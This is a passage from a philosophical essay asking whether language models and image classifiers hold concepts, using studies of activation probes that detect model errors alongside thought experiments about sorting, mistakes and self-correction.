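*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes a detector that combines two probes, one for the answer the model will give and one for the true answer, and reports an error when they disagree. When the model worked through problems in steps, the detectors in the study were 80–90% accurate in later layers. The model therefore seems to contain information about both numbers. But the researchers' program compares them, so the result doesn't show that the model does too.

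The evidence is thinner for image classifiers. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) describes a method that looks for signs of error in how activations change from layer to layer. It reached an average AUROC of 79% on small photographs, compared with 50–55% for methods based on confidence. But the standard deviation across three training runs was 25 points, so the average is a poor guide to what another run would achieve. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) adds a second classifier that sorts the first one's answers into right and wrong. This could make the whole system safer, but Davidson's question then applies to the second classifier, because it also sorts things using labels supplied by people during training.

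### Which standard?

Even a reliable error signal may show only that some standard is in use. The probe on Gemma's activations worked across thousands of questions on different subjects, so the direction it found doesn't show which concept a given answer involved. The child's sense that a spoon belongs in the box doesn't show which concept she is using either. On Ginsborg's account, she would have the same attitude whether she was sorting by colour or by shape, and her concept is GREEN because she is disposed to pick out green things. But a disposition to pick things out can't distinguish TRIANGLE from TRILATERAL, because both concepts apply to the same figures.

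We learn more from which answers a sorter takes back, and why. Suppose the dog breeder and the woman who has only the concept BARKER each let a barking seal into the kennel in the dark. When the light comes on, only the breeder takes it out, because only she made a mistake by her own standard.

This kind of evidence also helps distinguish the two nurses. If they discover that the groans come from a television, the nurse concerned about pain will put the painkillers away, but the one concerned about noise will still want the door shut. Likewise, a system might call a mole cancerous because of the ink around it. If it withdrew that answer on learning that a child had drawn the mark, we'd have some reason to think it had been using ink as a sign of something else. An ordinary skin classifier can't receive that information, so we can't infer from its lack of response whether it was using ink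 as a sign or just sorting by ink.

Corrected mistakes about triangles are harder to interpret. A child whose thumb covers part of a square might call it a triangle, then move her thumb and correct herself. Her correction fits both concepts, because the fourth corner and the fourth side come into view together. But suppose she takes back her answer at once when told only that she missed a corner, and has to think first when told only that she missed a side. That would favour TRIANGLE, for the same reason that direct and indirect steps distinguished systems F and G. Classifier E's check on itself favours neither concept, because it treats a mismatch between the number of corners and the number of sides as an error without giving either number priority.
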